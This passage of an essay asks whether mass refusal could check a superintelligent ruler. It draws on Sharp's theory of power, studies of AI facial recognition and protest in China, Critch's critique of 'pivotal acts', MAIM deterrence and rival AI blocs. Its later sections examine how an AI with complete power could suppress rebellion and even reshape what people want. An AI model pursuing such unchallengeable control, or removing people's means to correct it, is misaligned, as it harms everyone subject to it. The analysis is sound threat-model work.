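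Police and soldiers may also refuse to fire on protesters. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in a country of 16 million and knew a great deal about the opposition. But when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the government on 9 October 1989, the police and soldiers waiting nearby did not fire. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

Sharp makes withdrawing obedience sound easier than it usually is. Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, objects that Sharp neglects social structures. Workers could all walk out, but differences of pay, status and ethnicity divide them, and many benefit from the system they dislike. Martin adds that technology affects how far people can withdraw their support. A community that can feed and shelter itself is better able to resist, and telephones help resisters more than television does because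 people can talk to one another on them. By that standard, the farmers are in a stronger position than people in the region who depend on the system for electricity and hospitals.

### What machines could replace

Technology also affects how much the ruler needs its subjects. Sharp lists six sources of a ruler's power, and capable machines would weaken people's control over nearly all of them.

| Source of power | What a human ruler needs from people | What changes if machines do the work |
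|---|---|---|
| Authority | Belief in the ruler's right to command | It still helps, but order no longer depends on it |
| Human resources | Officials, soldiers and police who turn up for work | Robots and copies of software do their jobs |
| Skills and knowledge | Engineers, doctors and informers | People keep only what they know about their own lives |
| Habits and shared beliefs | A willingness to submit | The ruler needs them less and may be able to shape them |
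| Material resources | Workers in farms, mines and power stations | Owners of land and equipment have leverage only until the ruler can seize them |
| Punishment | Guards and judges willing to impose it | Nobody has a chance to refuse |

Being in a crowd would also protect people less. Suppose the police in a country of 10 million can arrest 10,000 people a day. They could arrest everyone in a crowd of 5,000, but if 350,000 people come out, the 3.5 per cent of the population that Chenoweth found so hard to defeat, each has only about a 3 per cent chance of arrest that day. Sharp expected disobedience to spread for this sort of reason, because punishment becomes less effective as fewer people obey. A system with enough machines to arrest everyone at once could keep the risk near 100 per cent however large the crowd.

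This assumes that machines also build, repair and power other machines. If the system still needed 50,000 technicians to keep its robots working, those technicians would be in the same position as the soldiers at Leipzig, and the system would have to keep them loyal.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Machines already do some surveillance at a small fraction of the cost and labour it used to require, as *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes. The best evidence on whether this reduces protest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with local police contracts for facial-recognition software. Police bought more of the software in the three months after unrest, so simply comparing protest levels in places with and without it would be misleading. Research on repression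 by human rulers has the same problem.

The researchers got round this problem by using the weather. Thunder, rain and poor visibility affect whether people come out to protest, and officials don't control the weather. The researchers used a statistical procedure to pick out the weather conditions that best predicted unrest on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They then tested whether those conditions led to less unrest in places where the police already had more of the software.

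A one-standard-deviation increase in the software police had bought (roughly, the gap between an average place and a well-equipped one) cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in the combination of software and high-resolution cameras cut it by at least half. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, so the result probably does not just reflect better local government. Police departments also hired fewer people the year after they bought the software, and more of their recruits worked at desks.

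The purchases, unlike the weather, were not close to random, and in some versions of the analysis the effect of the software alone was barely distinguishable from chance. Beraja and colleagues also say AI is not the main source of China's political stability.

Newer work suggests that facial recognition matters more than the cameras themselves. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, used 8.2 million street images to find surveillance cameras and compared their positions with those of 136,330 protests in China. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, but cameras alone made no reliable difference to a city's total. Cameras reduced protests only within about 200 metres, and some protests may have moved a street or two away. The paper's explanation is that facial recognition lets the authorities find organisers before a protest grows. Its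 figures show only an association, but they agree with the earlier study.

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), however, report in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that recorded dissent in China kept rising as digital control increased. Dissent might have risen faster without the surveillance, so this does not show that the technology fails. The researchers also point out that the Communist Party still relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations. China therefore shows what happens when machines help human enforcers, but not what would happen if machines replaced them.

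If a government is good enough at preventing unrest, it also becomes hard to tell whether people accept it. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024), Beraja says that autocracies "may end up looking less violent" because they can stop unrest before it happens. A lack of unrest in the region would therefore be poor evidence that its people accepted the system.

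### Would false alarms protect people?

Even very good surveillance makes mistakes. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is right 99 per cent of the time. It catches nearly all of the ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people. The government can ignore the alerts, which wastes the system, or act on them and anger people who have done nothing. If it requires stronger evidence before flagging anyone, to spare the innocent, it will miss more of the real threats.

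They argue that better AI will not remove this dilemma because real threats are rare, people change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and officials falsify the data to please their superiors. These problems are serious for the Chinese government but would probably be much smaller for a superintelligence. If it wrongly flagged one innocent person in a million, the example would produce about one false alarm instead of 10,000. It could also investigate every alert at once, without waiting for human analysts, and adapt as fast as people did. With no officials, nobody would falsify the data. Some uncertainty would remain, because even a perfect observer may be unable to identify a future rebel who has not yet decided to act.

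In Iran, AI cameras did not prevent millions of people from joining the uprising of January 2026, the country's largest protests since 1979. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Iran's human rulers still needed thousands of people who were willing to fire, but a ruler with armed machines would not need them.

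### Before the system exists

Sharp's theory applies best before anyone has built a superintelligent ruler. The companies that might build one need engineers, investors, land, electricity and the permission of governments, and people can withhold all of these. If the test case began at this stage, the farmers could vote, and the region could refuse to host data centres.

Opposition of this kind became more visible in the autumn of 2026:

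- **September.** Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that the AI companies were gambling with people's lives, according to Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can’t Fire*. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade.
- **9 October.** Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were planning for a public and political "revolt" after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack.
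- **Late November.** Mills reported that some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of handing decisions to AI, because they feared it was feeding a growing backlash. The same week, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, a possible presidential candidate in 2028, said that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

These events show that the companies take public anger seriously, but not that it has slowed them down. According to Herbst, the executives thought no regulation could pass yet and were trying to educate members of Congress so they could influence the rules adopted after a disaster. Altman and Brockman proposed their limits on AI capability on 30 November, though it is unclear whether the backlash influenced their proposal. Opponents will also lose leverage each year if AI takes over more of the engineers' work, since a strike by people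 the company no longer needs would not stop much.

### Announcing a plan to use force

Some people who fear a catastrophe think that the first safe and sufficiently powerful AI should forcibly stop everyone else from building one. They call this a "pivotal act", a single decisive action that puts the world on a safer path. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued against planning for one in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He accepted that if the world let other AI projects continue, one of them would probably cause human extinction. But he did not think the leading company should therefore shut them down itself. He suggested that it could instead show outsiders what its AI can do, to persuade them to support regulation.

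Critch thought a company's intention to attack other organisations would do harm long before anyone acted on it. Those organisations would not want to work with the company, and its own staff would begin to suspect one another of disloyalty. Rivals would hear of the plan from people who changed jobs, fear for their property and even their safety, and try to act first.

A small example shows how the treatment of losers affects a race. Two companies compete for a win worth 100 to either. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning. If only one hurries, it wins 80 per cent of the time. But a system built in a hurry has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing, compared with 5 per cent for one built carefully.

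| What the winner does | Value of hurrying | Value of being careful |
|---|---|---|
| Shuts the loser down, leaving it with 0 | 64 | 47.5 |
| Respects the loser's interests, leaving it with 80 | 79.2 | 85.5 |

If its rival is careful, each company does better to hurry when it expects the winner to destroy the loser, and better to be careful when losing is tolerable. If the rival hurries, even a company that expects good treatment does slightly better by hurrying too, by 72 to 70.2, so for generous terms to work, each company would also need some trust that the other will be careful.

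The same reasoning applies to a plan to rule people who refuse. If the 8 million announced that their system would govern everyone forever, the movement would have a strong reason to finish its rival system quickly and skip the safety tests. Keeping the plan secret would also be risky, because its discovery would confirm the movement's worst suspicions.

Critch's critics mostly doubted that persuasion could work. One replied that people who consider a pivotal act imagine a world in which most institutions do not care about the danger, so telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations does not help. "Humanity should do X", the commenter wrote, "is not a plan". Two months later, in a follow-up called *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggested that many institutions could change the world's course through many smaller acts, which would be harder to coordinate but less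 reckless. According to another commenter's paraphrase of the discussion of that follow-up, Yudkowsky objected that Critch's own example still relied on measures far outside what is politically acceptable.

So the dispute depends largely on whether governments will act in time. By late 2026 politicians were paying much more attention to AI than in 2022, which helps Critch's case, but that attention does not amount to regulation. Critch did think humanity should be able to shut down an out-of-control AI in an emergency, but he objected to letting AI companies prepare to do it.

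### While its power is incomplete

Once a very powerful system exists, citizens may be unable to stop it while other states still can. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a proposal on this, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project, so it has little reason to try. They believe something like this situation already exists, because the largest AI projects need huge facilities that are hard to hide. To reduce the risk of war, they want states to agree on which projects are acceptable and allow inspections. They also want to keep advanced chips and AI models away from terrorists. AI 2040's Plan A includes a similar mutual threat in a treaty.

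In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz takes the proposal seriously but doubts that deterrence is the default. Deterrence works only if each state believes that its rivals understand what superintelligence would mean, will notice an attempt to build it, and will risk a serious conflict to prevent it. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly judged that nobody would go far enough to stop it. The threshold for superintelligence is much vaguer than the threshold for a bomb, so governments would be tempted to tell themselves that a rival had not reached it yet. Interference might also delay a project by only a few months.

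The size of the prize makes deterrence harder. If winning is worth 100 to a state and being stopped would cost it 20, the state gains on average by trying unless its chance of being stopped is above 100/120, or about 83 per cent. If its rivals threatened a war that would cost it 400, a 20 per cent chance of war would be enough to deter it. But that threat is harder to believe, because the war would also devastate the rivals.

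Nuclear weapons could protect other states from a system that already exists, but only until it learned to defeat those weapons. Mowshowitz expects that a sufficiently strong AI could upset nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state also protects its own interests first. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France agreed to give part of Czechoslovakia to Germany without including the Czechoslovak government in the talks. A friendly power might similarly give up the region's courts in exchange for a promise about missiles.

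### Rival blocs

If deterrence held but nobody stopped building AI, the world could divide into blocs, each governed by its own system. Dissenters would then regain some of the outside remedies that a singleton removes, such as moving abroad, as long as the blocs let people leave.

Nobody has any experience of such blocs, so the best guide is what makes peace between states last. The blocs would probably be more stable if:

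- they grew at similar rates, because a bloc that expects to fall behind has reason to fight early;
- defence were easier than attack, so that nobody gained much by striking first;
- each could check what the others were building;
- they had settled their borders, including which bloc governed the region.

The first condition may be the hardest to meet. If two AIs started with equal abilities, and one doubled its abilities every six months while the other took twelve, the faster one would be four times as capable after two years. A slower bloc could ask for inspections or a share of the faster one's technology, but it would have to ask while it was still strong enough to penalize a refusal.

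More blocs would give dissenters more choice but could also lead to more wars. Two blocs form one pair that might fight, while five form ten pairs. If each pair had a 0.5 per cent chance of war every year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one war in 50 years would be about 22 per cent with two blocs and 92 per cent with five. Alliances could raise or lower the actual risk.

Rivalry would also affect how each bloc governed itself. Mowshowitz asks how people could stay in control if their competitors had fully unleashed their own superintelligence. A bloc that waited a week for its parliament to approve each military decision might lose to one that let its AI decide in a second. People in every bloc could then hand final authority to their AI out of fear of the others, even if most would have preferred to keep it.

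Peace between the blocs might not help the region either. AIs that could read one another's code might make reliable agreements to end the arms race, but they might also agree to return refugees or merge into a single ruler. A merger would remove the risk of war between them, but it would also end the outside help that dissenters had relied on.

### Once its power is complete

Suppose the system can watch everyone, enforce its own orders and produce everything it needs, and that no rival can challenge it. Armed rebellion would almost certainly fail, and strikes would do it little harm. The region would have almost nothing to threaten it with in a negotiation. The system might also keep the country together without visible violence by stopping each attempt to secede before it began.

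The prospect of rebellion gives a ruler with complete power hardly any reason to hold back. This undermines a common practical argument against imposing rule, which is that people will rebel and the ruler will regret it. The argument is still a reasonable warning to a human government, though the outcome of rebellion varies even there, and to a company or system that has not yet gained complete power.

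Locke thought people may resist a ruler who abuses their trust once every legal remedy has failed. He didn't expect this to cause constant revolts, because people put up with a great deal before they rebel. If resistance to a superintelligent ruler cannot succeed, a mistake in the system's values could last as long as the system does. Whoever imposes such a ruler takes away people's means of correcting that mistake, and so needs a much better justification than someone imposing a government that people could overthrow.

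Refusal might still matter if the system cared about the people refusing. Sharp's point about the ditch applies to some aims that no machine could achieve by itself. The system could build a school without the farmers' help, but it could not make them value what the school taught just by forcing their children to attend. A ruler that wanted its subjects to live lives they endorsed would fail if they rejected the lives it gave them, though a ruler that wanted only minerals could ignore them.

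The system might avoid that failure by changing what people want rather than how it governs. It might also never learn that anything was wrong if people were afraid to speak. *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, which describes an experiment in Kazakhstan, presents evidence that surveillance discourages political speech by signalling that a government can repress people. Even a well-meaning ruler would therefore need to let people refuse safely and in public, and it would have to choose to do this because nobody could force it to.
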